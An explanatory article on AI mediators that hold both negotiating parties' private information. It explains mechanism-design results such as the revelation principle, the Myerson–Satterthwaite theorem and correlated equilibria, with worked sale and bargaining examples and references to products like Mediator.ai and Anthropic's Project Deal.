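# AI mediators that hold both sides' private information: what they can reveal and what they can guarantee

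## What is an AI mediator between two adversaries, and why would either side lie to it?

An AI mediator is a computer program, now usually run on a large language model, that receives private information from each side of a negotiation and then proposes terms to both. Suppose the seller of a used car privately tells the program she would accept as little as $6,000, and the buyer privately tells it he would pay up to $9,000. Any price between those figures leaves both better off than no sale, and the program can propose one immediately because it has both figures. But each side can guess how the program will use what they tell it, and the buyer can see that if he had said $7,000, the proposed price would probably have been lower.

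Economists have worked on this problem for half a century under the name of mechanism design. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), Leonid Hurwicz, who started the field, described a mechanism in 1960 as a system in which people send messages to one another or to a "message center", and a preset rule turns the messages into an outcome. For a long time the message center was mostly a device for proving theorems. Language models have made it something people can buy, because users can now tell it what they want in ordinary words.

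### Mediators, arbitrators and delegates

A mediator hears both sides and can propose an outcome, but either side may refuse and walk away. An arbitrator also hears both sides, but imposes an outcome. A delegate hears one side and bargains on its behalf. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* summarises a framework by the negotiation researchers Jared Curhan and Jonathan Gratch, which sorts the uses of AI by the system's position: in front of a party as its agent, beside it, behind it, or between the two parties. Only in the position between the parties does a single system receive private information from both.

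Automated mediators are older than language models. Chalamish and Kraus (2010), in *AutoMed*, built a program that elicited two negotiators' preferences over several issues, monitored their talks and proposed possible solutions. A recent commercial example is Mediator.ai, which opened in April 2026. Its founder, according to EarlyTerms' *Mediator AI* (2026), is Ian Clarke of the peer-to-peer network Freenet, who announced it and described its method under a username on the programmers' forum Hacker News (sanity, 2026, *Show HN*). A language model interviews each party separately about what it wants. Language models are poor at scoring how much a person would like a draft agreement but good at judging which of two drafts that person would prefer, so the system uses many such comparisons to estimate a utility, or numerical score, for each draft. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies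 and recombines the best drafts, then searches for an agreement that both parties are likely to accept. The target is the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal.

In the discussion under the same post, the maker of a rival product called DecisionLayer offered AI arbitration with a court-enforceable decision within seven days for a flat $500. Once the parties consent to arbitration, they can't reject the decision.

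The best-documented delegates so far come from a week-long market that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran among its San Francisco staff in December 2025. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 employees each received a $100 budget and told Claude, in an interview of under ten minutes, what they would sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each person's answers went into the instructions of their own Claude agent. The agents then posted listings, haggled in the office chat system and closed deals without human approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later brought in the goods and exchanged them.

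Anthropic also ran three copies of the market for study, and in two of them each participant had an even chance of getting a weaker model as agent. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, where the median price was $12. One broken bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when the stronger model was the seller's agent and $38 when the weaker one was. Participants rated the deals equally fair with either model. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had stated at interview. This fits the idea that the stated figure matters more than the tone, although people with better things to sell would also state higher figures.

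When each side has its own delegate, part of the contest is over who has the better one. *AI Mediators* (2025) treats the choice of delegate as a game in which each player picks an agent and the payoffs depend on how the chosen agents fare against each other. A player has little reason to lie to its own delegate. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a buyer who wishes to pay $500 but would pay $1,000 if absolutely necessary. His agent needs to know the ceiling to decide when to accept and when to walk away, but the seller's agent could use the same figure to raise the price. One remedy the paper lists is to give the exact values to a mediator, which constructs an agreement without revealing either side's figures to the other.

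That remedy prevents leaks, but the buyer still has a reason to lie, because the ceiling he reports helps set the price he pays even if only the mediator sees it.

### Six definitions and one example

A simple sale can show how strong the motive to lie is. A seller owns an object that is worth s to her (her cost) and b to the buyer. The two values are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each party knows its own value but only the range of the other's. The seller reports s′ to the mediator and the buyer reports b′, truthfully or not. The standard terms for analyzing such a sale come from *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983).

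- A valuation, or type, is what the deal is worth to a party, which at first only that party knows: s for the seller, b for the buyer.
- A mechanism is a rule, fixed in advance, that turns the reports into an outcome: a probability of trade q(s′, b′) and a payment x(s′, b′).
- A mechanism is incentive compatible if each party does best by reporting truthfully, given that the other does. For the buyer: E[b·q(s, b) − x(s, b)] ≥ E[b·q(s, b′) − x(s, b′)] for every true b and every false b′, where E averages over the seller's possible costs. The seller's condition mirrors it.
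- It is individually rational if no party expects to do worse by taking part than by walking away: E[b·q − x] ≥ 0 for every b, and E[x − s·q] ≥ 0 for every s.
- It has budget balance if the buyer's payment is exactly the seller's receipt, with no outside subsidy: x(buyer) = x(seller).
- It is ex post efficient if trade happens exactly when the buyer values the object more: q = 1 when b > s, and q = 0 when b < s.

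Individual rationality and incentive compatibility are weaker than they may look. Individual rationality applies when a party knows its own valuation but not the other's, so it allows an occasional bad deal as long as the party does no worse on average than by staying out. Incentive compatibility, in this form, requires only that honesty be a party's best strategy when the other side is honest too. Hurwicz's original 1972 notion was stricter and required truth to be the best report whatever the other side reported. This is now called dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, and a posted price satisfies it. If the mediator announces a price of 0.5 before hearing from either side and asks only who is willing to trade, a buyer with a valuation of 0.9 gains nothing by understating it, because his answer cannot change the price.

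### The midpoint mediator

The obvious mediator assumes both reports are true. If b′ is at least s′, it proposes a sale at the midpoint, (s′ + b′)/2. Otherwise it says there is no deal to make. If both sides told the truth, every worthwhile trade would go through and they would share the gain equally.

Now take a buyer with value v who expects the seller to be honest, and let him report r. He gets the object whenever the seller's cost is at most r, which has probability r. In those cases the cost averages r/2, so the price averages halfway between r/2 and r, or 3r/4. His expected gain is therefore

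r × (v − 3r/4) = vr − 3r²/4.

This is largest where v − 3r/2 = 0, that is, at r = 2v/3. A buyer worth 0.9 says 0.6.

If the buyer reports 0.6, he loses every deal with a seller whose cost lies between 0.6 and 0.9, but each of those deals would have brought him at most 0.15. He pays 0.15 less in every remaining deal, so his expected gain rises by a third, from 0.2025 to 0.27. The risk of losing the sale limits how far he shades his report but doesn't stop him from shading it, though people sometimes cite that risk as the reason honesty is the better strategy in mediation.

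By the same reasoning, the seller overstates its cost s and reports (1 + 2s)/3, so a seller whose cost is 0.5 reports about 0.67. If this buyer and seller each expect the other to be honest, the midpoint mediator receives 0.6 from the buyer and 0.67 from the seller. It reports that no deal is possible, even though a trade would have produced a gain of 0.4 for them to share.

The incentive to lie also arises when each side has only two possible valuations instead of a spread from 0 to 1. In Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), an object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer, all equally likely. Under the midpoint rule, a seller who values the object at $0 and says so expects a profit of $30, because she sells at $10 half the time and at $50 the other half. If she claims $80, she sells only half the time,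 to the $100 buyer, but at $90, so she expects $45.

The calculation applies directly to Mediator.ai. When the only thing to settle is a price p, the Nash bargaining solution maximises (b − p) × (p − s), and the maximum is at p = (b + s)/2, so in this example a perfect Nash mediator is the midpoint mediator. Under sanity's launch post, one user predicted that people would demand the maximum and exaggerate how much they cared, and that the more demanding party would get more. Another answered that Nash's solution is immune to this, since multiplying all of one's scores by a million changes nothing. That is true of multiplying, but a buyer who says 0.6 when he means 0.9 is misstating the price at which he would walk away, and the solution depends on that price. The Nash solution gives users no incentive to be candid, though some may be anyway, because shading a whole interview about a divorce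 or a business partnership is harder than shading one number.

### The revelation principle

The parties might do better with a different procedure, such as several rounds of offers, sealed bids, or a deadline. There are too many possible procedures to check one at a time, but the revelation principle makes that unnecessary. For any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure, there is a mediator that produces the same outcomes and to which both parties do best to report truthfully. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither party gains by changing only its own.) Allan Gibbard found the first version of the principle in 1973, and several economists later extended it independently.

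The proof starts with the old procedure and its equilibrium strategies, including any lies. The new mediator asks each party in confidence for its true valuation. It works out what a party with that valuation would have said or done in the old procedure, runs the procedure on those simulated moves, and proposes the result. In an equilibrium of the old procedure, no party could gain by acting as though its valuation were different (in Myerson's phrase, "by lying to himself"), so no party can gain by lying to the new mediator.

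Under the midpoint rule, for example, when both parties shade and both know it, neither can shade quite as much as the buyer above, who counted on an honest seller. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which, wherever trade is possible, the buyer reports 2b/3 + 1/12 and the seller reports 2s/3 + 1/4. The buyer who values the item at 0.9 now reports about 0.68. They trade only if b exceeds s by at least 1/4. The honest copy, which Myerson and Satterthwaite write out, asks both parties for their true values, proposes a trade only if b′ is at least s′ + 1/4, and sets the price at (s′ + b′ + 0.5)/3. This rule already includes the buyer's shading, so shading again lowers his expected gain. If the seller is honest, the buyer expects about 0.211 from reporting 0.9 and 0.166 from reporting 0.6.

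Honesty alone therefore brings no extra deals. The honest mediator must turn away exactly the pairs that the liars' equilibrium would have turned away, because closing those deals would change what the parties gain from lying. The principle is useful for finding limits. If no truthful mediator can achieve an outcome, no haggling, auction or AI protocol can achieve it either. Myerson and Satterthwaite used this to prove that no bargaining procedure closes every worthwhile deal in this example without a subsidy.

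The revelation principle is hard to use as a blueprint because the mediator has to know which valuations are likely, and an AI mediating a used-car sale won't have the true distribution of what strangers will pay. The principle also guarantees only that honesty is an equilibrium, and there may be others. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites work that found uncountably many equilibria under the midpoint rule when valuations have a continuous range. Some are as good as incentives allow, and in others all the gains from trade disappear. Myerson's version, with two valuations each, has three equilibria. In one, the seller always claims $80 and the buyer is honest. In another, the buyer always claims $20 and the seller is honest. In the third, each party with room to give hides it 60 per cent of the time, so the most valuable trade, between a $0 seller and a $100 buyer, fails 36 per cent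 of the time.

### Honesty, obedience and the mediator's word

So far we have assumed that the mediator follows its rule and that the parties take its advice. Either assumption can fail, whether or not the parties tell the truth.

Myerson distinguishes honesty from obedience, which means doing what the mediator recommends. In a sale, an obedient party accepts the recommended price, or accepts that there is no deal, and doesn't bargain further. Myerson assumes obedience in his trading example, provided the trade makes neither side worse off, because a party who made a different offer after the recommendation would look weak, and the other side would hold out for more. Unlike an arbitrator, a mediator has to worry about disobedience, because its proposals reveal information. A buyer who reported 0.6 to the midpoint mediator and hears a price of 0.55 can work out that the seller reported 0.5.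 He may then prefer to bypass the mediator and offer her 0.51.

A third issue is whether the mediator itself can be trusted. Myerson's theory starts from a "trustworthy central mediator", and the revelation principle depends on that trustworthiness. The buyer who values the item at 0.9 reports it truthfully because the mediator has promised to do the shading he would otherwise do himself. Once the mediator has the number, it could break that promise by proposing a price of 0.85 or letting the seller know how much room there is, and the buyer might never find out. Economists use the term "commitment" for the ability to stick to an announced rule after learning the reports. With an AI product, commitment depends on the model and on whoever runs it. Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion* describes one AI mediation platform whose first testers said they would feel more comfortable with a human in the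 process. The company rebuilt it around a human overseer, who can read both sides' intake chats, including any limit price typed there, and the private feedback each side gives on proposals.

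## Why can no mediator close every worthwhile deal?

Even if the mediator always keeps its word and both parties always do what it recommends, no rule it could use will complete every sale that would benefit both buyer and seller. This is the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in 1983.

### What the theorem assumes

Again, one buyer and one seller bargain over a single object. Their valuations are independent, so neither party can infer anything about the other's valuation from its own. The ranges of possible valuations overlap, and every value in each range has some chance of occurring. Both parties are risk neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain in money. Either can stay out if it expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, no mechanism can be incentive compatible, individually rational and ex post efficient at the same time.

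The theorem applies only when the seller's possible minimum prices overlap with the buyer's possible maximum prices, so that nobody can be sure at the outset that there is a deal to make. If every possible seller would accept 0.4 and every possible buyer would pay 0.6, the mediator could announce a price of 0.5 and close every deal without asking either side anything.

Before this result, William Vickrey had shown that no mechanism can close every worthwhile deal without a subsidy if honesty has to be a dominant strategy. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet then required only the weaker kind of incentive compatibility and found mechanisms that close every worthwhile deal with no outside money. However, a party who already knows its valuation may expect to lose by taking part in one. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that if that party is free to refuse, closing every worthwhile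 deal without a subsidy is again impossible.

### Why the money runs out

The proof starts from the surplus the mediator must leave each party so that it tells the truth. Suppose one buyer values the object at 0.9 and another values it at 0.6. If the first buyer reports 0.6, he gets the object as often as the second and pays the same, but the object is worth 0.3 more to him whenever he gets it. To keep him honest, the mediator must therefore give him an expected surplus of at least the 0.6 buyer's, plus 0.3 times the 0.6 buyer's chance of trading. Economists call this extra surplus an information rent.

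The same comparison works for buyers whose valuations differ by a hair. As the valuation rises, the buyer's expected surplus has to rise at a rate equal to his probability of trading:

U(b) = U(0) + ∫₀ᵇ P(t) dt,

where U(b) is the expected surplus of a buyer with valuation b and P(t) is the chance that a buyer with valuation t gets the object.

Suppose the mediator closes every worthwhile deal in the uniform example. A buyer with valuation t then trades whenever the seller's cost is below t, which has probability t. The buyer with valuation 0 would stay out if he expected a loss, so U(b) is at least b²/2. The 0.9 buyer must therefore expect a gain of at least 0.405. Averaged over all buyers, the rent is 1/6.

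Sellers can also pretend to have a higher cost. By the same steps, a seller with cost s must expect a gain of at least (1 − s)²/2, which also averages 1/6. The two sides together therefore need at least 1/3 on average, but the gains available, b − s when that is positive and zero otherwise, average only 1/6. To close every worthwhile deal, the mediator would need an outside subsidy averaging at least 1/6.

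For other distributions, Myerson and Satterthwaite give the smallest sufficient subsidy as the integral of (1 − F_B(t)) × F_S(t) over the overlap of the two ranges, where F_B(t) and F_S(t) are the chances that the buyer's and the seller's valuations lie below t. This is positive whenever the ranges overlap. McAfee (2007) shows in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that the full gains from trade equal the same integral taken over all values. So if buyer and seller have the same range, the subsidy needed equals the full gains whatever the distributions, as in the uniform case, where both are 1/6.

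The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism closes every worthwhile deal, but it needs outside money to do so. The buyer pays the seller's reported cost, and the seller receives the buyer's reported valuation. Neither party's report affects its own price, so neither can gain by lying. If the seller's cost is 0.5 and the buyer's valuation is 0.9, the buyer pays 0.5 and the seller receives 0.9. Each gains 0.4, which is the entire gain from the trade, and someone else has to cover the 0.4 difference between the two payments.

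### The best feasible rule

Without someone to cover the shortfall, the mediator has to choose which deals to give up. In the uniform example, the budget constraint holds exactly when b − s averages at least 1/2 over the deals that go through. If every worthwhile deal goes through, the average is only 1/3.

A deal with a gap above 1/2 brings in more money than the rents it creates, and that surplus can cover the shortfall on deals with smaller gaps. The best rule therefore starts with the widest gaps and works down until the surplus runs out, which happens at a gap of exactly 1/4. The expected gain is then 9/64, or about 84 per cent of the full gains. Only 56 per cent of worthwhile deals go through, but the lost deals are the ones with the smallest gains.

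| Rule | A sale happens when | Worthwhile deals closed | Expected gain | Share of full gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full efficiency, with a subsidy of 1/6 | b > s | 100% | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best rule without a subsidy | b ≥ s + 1/4 | 56% | 9/64 | 84% |
| Posted price of 1/2 | s ≤ 1/2 ≤ b | 50% | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker who maximizes profit | b ≥ s + 1/2 | 25% | 1/12 | 50%, half of it kept by the broker |

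People can reach the 9/64 without any special mediator. They do so in the midpoint-rule equilibrium from Chatterjee and Samuelson's *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, with asks of 2s/3 + 1/4 and bids of 2b/3 + 1/12. To check the buyer's side, note that the asks are then spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. A buyer with valuation v who bids r trades with probability (3/2)(r − 1/4) and pays 3r/4 + 1/16 on average, so he expects

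(3/2)(r − 1/4) × (v − 3r/4 − 1/16).

This is largest at r = 2v/3 + 1/12, as the equilibrium requires. The liars close the same deals as the best truthful rule, so they earn the same 9/64. No equilibrium of any voluntary bargaining game does better in this example.

The best rule also sometimes requires the mediator to announce that there is no deal when it knows there is one. A seller at 0.5 and a buyer at 0.7 would both be happy with a price of 0.6, but the mediator has to send them away. It must also be able to stick to that refusal, which is a separate difficulty. A posted price of 1/2 requires no such pretence and loses only another 9 per cent of the full gains. It also allows some deals that the best rule blocks, such as one between a seller at 0.4 and a buyer at 0.6.

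The broker's row matters to anyone selling mediation for a commission. The most profitable broker in this example offers the seller b − 1/2, charges the buyer s + 1/2, and keeps the difference when both accept. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that such a broker must restrict trade to profit. Here the restriction eliminates half the possible gains from trade, and the broker takes half of the rest.

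### How much is lost with other distributions?

The 84 per cent figure applies to the uniform example, and for decades nobody knew how bad the worst case could be. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, June 2026) shows that, for any independent, nonnegative valuations with finite expected gains, the best feasible rule secures at least half of the full gains. The previous best guarantee was about 32 per cent. For some distributions, the best rule secures barely more than half. In the paper's bad case, the seller has a sizeable chance of having the lowest possible cost and the buyer a sizeable chance of having the highest possible valuation. The mediator collects money from the deal between those two and spends it on deals involving only one of them, and all the gains between middling buyers and middling sellers are lost. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient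 in Multidimensional Markets* (2026) extends the guarantee of one half to a general class of markets with several goods.

To use the best rule, the mediator must know the distributions. A cruder procedure shifts this burden to the parties by tossing a coin to decide which of them makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the uniform example this yields 1/8, the same as the posted price. According to Liu and colleagues' survey of the literature, the coin toss always secures at least 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the full gains, and in some cases no more than 44 per cent.

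Posted prices have no such guaranteed minimum. McAfee showed that if the buyer's median valuation is above the seller's median cost, any price between the medians secures at least half of the full gains. If the buyer's median is below the seller's, even the best posted price can secure an arbitrarily small share. Lin, Dong and Yu (2026) prove in *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* that the best posted price always secures at least about 74 per cent of total welfare. But total welfare includes what the object is worth to a seller who keeps it, so in the uniform example a mediator who never closed a deal would secure 75 per cent. The gains from trade are a better measure of a mediator, and Lin and colleagues find that the posted price's worst-case share of them shrinks towards zero, though slowly, as the possible gains become small relative to the seller's initial welfare.

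If a mediator wants honesty to be a dominant strategy and passes the buyer's whole payment to the seller, it can use only posted prices and lotteries over posted prices. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026) examines whether it helps to burn money, which means charging the buyer more than the seller receives and discarding the difference. With randomization, burning money can leave both traders many times better off than any posted price would. But it still guarantees no fixed fraction of the full gains from trade, and it doesn't help if the mediator needs only the weaker kind of incentive compatibility.

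### Why a more intelligent mediator doesn't help

Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit applies however clever the mediator is. It holds "no matter what the rules of their bargaining game might be", provided the parties play rationally and can refuse to take part. The proof uses only the fact that the mediator treats a buyer who values the good at 0.9 the same as one who values it at 0.6 if both behave identically.

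A better language model doesn't by itself remove the limit, even if it asks subtler questions over more rounds and checks the answers against each other. A long interview is still a bargaining procedure, and by the revelation principle there is an equivalent procedure in which both sides report truthfully, which is subject to the same limit. If the 0.9 buyer can give every answer that a 0.6 buyer would give, no interview can tell them apart. If he can't, because he contradicts himself or the model can look up what he paid for his last three cars, then the mediator has information beyond what he chose to report and the theorem no longer applies as it stands. Wang's *Towards Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* also lists work that gets around the theorem by managing what the parties themselves learn.

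A model that had studied thousands of used-car sales could still estimate the distributions better than a human mediator, and so come closer to the best feasible rule. A mediator may even do better than the theory allows when people haggle for themselves, because they often shade their reports clumsily or not at all. But a buyer whose own AI adviser has worked out his best report is much closer to the rational party in the proof.

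Letting the parties keep talking until they reach a deal doesn't help either. McAfee cites work by Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere in which they eventually reach one, but the delay uses up as much of the gain as the refusals would have.

To close more deals, then, one of the theorem's other assumptions has to give way.

### Outside money, or signing up early

With a large enough subsidy, the VCG mechanism closes every worthwhile deal, as Babaioff and colleagues note. In the uniform example, the deals that the best unsubsidized rule gives up are worth 5/192 in total, or about 0.026, while the subsidy that closes them is 1/6, more than six times as much. The buyer and seller receive this money, but it is hard to see why an outsider would pay it. The subsidy also invites collusion. If the buyer reports 1 and the seller reports 0, the buyer pays nothing and the seller receives 1, even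 if neither values the object.

The parties could fund the subsidy themselves if they signed up before learning their valuations. Each would then expect to gain 1/6 from the VCG mechanism and would be willing to pay a fee of 1/12 (about 0.083) in advance, and the two fees would cover the subsidy on average. Once they know their valuations, some would refuse to pay. A buyer who values the object at 0.3 expects to gain only 0.045, and every buyer with a valuation below about 0.41 would stay out. The scheme therefore works for a clause that two companies write into a joint venture years before any sale, but not for two strangers who already know their valuations when they come to a mediator.

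### Valuations that take only a few values

Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which their theorem's conclusion fails. Suppose the object is worth 1 or 4 to the seller and 0 or 3 to the buyer, with all combinations equally likely. The only worthwhile deal is between a seller who values the object at 1 and a buyer who values it at 3. Both would accept a posted price of 2, so that price closes every worthwhile deal.

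Having few possible values isn't enough, though. In an example from Myerson's Nobel lecture, the seller's value is $0 or $80 and the buyer's is $20 or $100, so three of the four pairs should trade. The $100 buyer needs a rent of at least $40, because he could pose as the $20 buyer and trade half the time. The $0 seller needs $40 for the same reason. The rents average $40 and the gains from trade average only $35, so the gains can't cover the rents. The exception requires values that happen to leave room for a price between them. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that even in their counterexample, spreading any small probability density over the two ranges makes it impossible again to close every worthwhile deal.

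### Side bets on correlated valuations

The assumption that each side's private information is independent of the other's is often false. For example, two people haggling over a used car have both seen the same rust, which affects what the car is worth to each of them. Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, showed that when bidders have information about each other's valuations, a seller can design an auction that earns as much as if he knew every bidder's valuation.

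The mediator can use a bet to discourage lying. Suppose a buyer with a high valuation thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the seller's cost is high, and a buyer with a low valuation thinks the chance is 40 per cent. Anyone who reports a low valuation must also accept a bet in which he wins $2 if the seller reports a low cost and loses $3 if she reports a high one. An honest low-valuation buyer breaks even on average. A high-valuation buyer who reports a low valuation loses $1 on average, and the mediator can raise the stakes until this loss outweighs any gain from lying.

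In an auction, the seller can take the other side of these bets. This is harder between one buyer and one seller, because the seller's own report decides who wins. *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design* (McAfee and Reny, 1992) nevertheless showed that two-person bargaining has an efficient solution when valuations are correlated and their distributions meet certain conditions. McAfee and Reny concluded that the rents come from the assumption of independence, not from private information as such.

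The impossibility still matters in practice, partly because the bets get very large when the correlation is weak. With chances of 51 and 49 per cent in place of 60 and 40, the mediator would need stakes of about $25,000 to cancel a $1,000 temptation, and I would not expect an AI mediator to require that for a car sale. The scheme fails if a party can't pay or dislikes risk, and *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) credits a researcher named Robert with proving that full extraction fails in both cases. The mediator also has to know exactly what each type of buyer believes. If two buyers with different valuations can hold the same beliefs about the seller, no bet separates them. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, traced the full-extraction result to a special choice of which beliefs the model allows.

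### Shared ownership

The impossibility also depends on one party owning the whole object. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) examines when something partners own jointly, such as a divorcing couple's house, can always go to the partner who values it most. With two partners and uniformly distributed valuations, this is possible as long as neither owns more than about 79 per cent.

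Equal partners can use a simple procedure in which each submits a sealed bid, and the higher bidder takes the house and pays the other the difference between the bids. In the uniform case, a partner with valuation v does best to bid v²/2 if the other follows the same rule, so the partner who values the house more always gets it. A partner with a valuation of 0.5 has the least to gain, but still expects about 0.29 from the procedure, compared with 0.25 from keeping half the house.

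It works because a partner doesn't know whether they will end up buying or selling. Sellers gain by overstating their valuation and buyers by understating it, so a partner who might do either has a reason to lie in each direction. For a partner whose valuation is 0.5, buying and selling are equally likely, so the two incentives cancel out and the mediator needs to pay very little to get an honest report.

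Many partnership contracts contain a different clause, under which one side names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. Cramton and colleagues show that this clause is inefficient, because the first side generally won't name its true valuation. When shares are unequal, their own procedure adds side payments before the bidding, and the mediator must know the distribution of valuations to calculate them. They call this requirement disappointing, since the partners probably know the distribution better than the mediator does.

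This way around the limit requires less of the parties than the others and covers disputes that people do bring to mediators, but it does not help an ordinary buyer and seller.

### Risk aversion and wealth

Risk-averse parties shade less, because they are more afraid of losing the deal. *Ex-post constrained-efficient bilateral trade with risk-averse traders* finds that certain simple mechanisms generally approach full efficiency as risk aversion grows without limit. Garratt and Pycia (2015), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that exact efficiency is possible with realistic amounts of money at stake if the parties accept a lottery.

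In their example, each party's utility is its money multiplied by 1 + θ if it has the object, where θ is its private valuation, and just its money if it doesn't. Suppose both start with $10,000. The mediator tosses a coin, and the winner gets the object and all $20,000. The seller's expected utility is unchanged, and the buyer's is higher. Neither has a reason to lie, because the mediator never uses their reports. The result is efficient because money is worth more to whoever has the object, so separating the two wastes value.

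Few people would agree to this for a used car, but the example is deliberately extreme, and the general result uses milder lotteries. It requires that people want the object more as they get richer, and that their utilities don't depend too heavily on what they keep private. In a later version of the paper, Garratt and Pycia conclude that under empirically grounded assumptions about risk aversion, two parties can trade efficiently despite substantial private information. The room for efficient trade shrinks as the parties get closer to risk-neutral. Two companies negotiating a small contract are probably close to risk-neutral, so the result is better suited to the sale of a house or a family business.

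### Several assets, or many traders

Most negotiations cover more than one issue. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) studied two parties and two different assets, and found that whether extra issues give a mediator more room to close a deal depends on who owns which asset.

| | One party owns both assets | Each party owns one |
|---|---|---|
| Assets worth more together (complements) | Impossible | Possible for some distributions |
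| Assets worth less together (substitutes) | Possible for some distributions | Impossible |

Suppose two firms each hold one patent, and the pair would be worth more to either firm than the two patents could ever be worth apart. Combining the patents is then always right, and the only open question is which firm should own both. This resembles the case of the partners and their house, and efficiency is possible for a similar reason.

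In the other favourable case, one party owns two assets that are substitutes and may be better off giving one away. Figueroa and Skreta's result here requires that owners can't freely discard an unwanted asset, as with a patent that carries maintenance fees or a licence with compliance duties. If they can, the result no longer holds. In the two impossible cells, no choice of distributions removes the impossibility.

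Adding traders is more reliable than adding assets. Cramton and colleagues cite a calculation by Thomas Gresik and Mark Satterthwaite for uniform valuations, in which six buyers and six sellers trading together realize 99.31 per cent of the possible gains from trade. With that many traders, each one's report has little effect on the price, so a trader gains little by misreporting. A platform that pools buyers and sellers of the same model of car could therefore close nearly every worthwhile deal. Pooling can't help the parties to a lawsuit, who can bargain only with each other.

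## What can a mediator achieve by talking alone?

The best rule for a sale works only if the buyer and seller carry out whatever the mediator proposes. Many mediators can't enforce a decision or pay anybody. They can only send each side a private message, and each side then acts in its own interest. These messages can still leave both sides better off, even when neither has private information to report.

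### Private recommendations

Suppose two business partners fall out, and each can concede or hold firm. If both hold firm, the business collapses and neither gets anything. The table gives the first partner's payoff and then the second's.

| | Second partner concedes | Second partner holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| First partner concedes | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| First partner holds firm | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this game chicken, and the payoffs come from Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). Without a mediator, the game has three equilibria. In two of them, one partner holds firm and the other, expecting this, concedes. In the third, each partner chooses at random, conceding with probability 2/3. Each then gets 14/3 (about 4.67) on average, and the business collapses one time in nine.

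A mediator can randomly draw one of the three outcomes in which the business survives, each with probability 1/3, and tell each partner only their own part. If both follow the advice, each gets (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average. A partner told to hold firm knows that the other was told to concede, and obeys because holding firm brings 7 while conceding brings 6. A partner told to concede knows only that the other is equally likely to have been told to concede or to hold firm. Conceding then brings an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and holding firm (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so this partner obeys too.

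The plan is a correlated equilibrium: a set of odds for private recommendations under which each player does best to follow the one that arrives, as long as the other player does the same. Let p(j, k) be the probability that the mediator recommends j to the first player and k to the second, and let u(j, k) be the first player's payoff. The condition is

Σₖ p(j, k) × [u(j, k) − u(q, k)] ≥ 0

for every recommendation j and every alternative q, with a matching condition for the second player.

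If the mediator announces the whole draw, the plan fails. When the partners hear that both should concede, each sees that holding firm would bring 7 instead of 6, and if both act on this they get nothing. A public draw can only choose among the equilibria the partners already had, and no such draw gives the partners more than 14/3 each on average. The extra third of a point depends on neither partner knowing for certain what the other heard.

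With different odds, the mediator can raise the average to 5.25. It tells both partners to concede half the time, and a quarter of the time each, it tells one to hold firm while the other concedes. It can't raise the average further, because a partner told to concede would then be so confident that the other was conceding too that they would hold firm instead. Telling the partners more doesn't help either. Aumann shows that if players would follow a plan when they know more than their own recommendations, they would also follow it when they know only their own recommendations.

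Recommendations help here because both partners want to avoid the collapse. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, every correlated equilibrium mixes strategies that were already optimal, so the mediator changes nothing. The players also have to agree on the odds of the draw. Aumann gives a game in which players who disagree about those odds each expect to win 3 from the other.

People don't always follow such advice, even when it is in their interest. In *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024) used a version of chicken in which a public and a private device offered the same expected payoff, the highest that any correlated equilibrium could give. How often people followed the recommendations still differed significantly between the two devices and within each.

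### Lying and then disobeying

When the parties also have private information (their types), the mediator has to ask for it before recommending anything. It first announces a plan, which sets the odds of each pair of recommendations for every pair of reports. Each party then reports its type in confidence, the mediator draws a pair of recommendations using those odds, and each party sees only its own recommendation before acting. The plan is a communication equilibrium if each party does best by reporting truthfully and then obeying, given that the other does the same. The concept comes from work by Myerson in 1982 and Françoise Forges in 1986.

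Write U(t; r, d) for the expected payoff of a party whose true type is t, who reports r, and who then follows some private rule d for turning recommendations into actions. The condition is

U(t; t, obey) ≥ U(t; r, d) for every t, r and d.

The inequality requires only obedience when r is fixed at the truth, and only honesty when d is fixed at "obey". The full condition is stronger than the two combined, because it also rules out double deviations, in which a party lies to the mediator and then disobeys. For example, a strong state might claim to be weak, work out from the mediator's proposal that its opponent is weak, and attack. The state gains only by doing both, because the lie produces the information that makes disobeying worthwhile.

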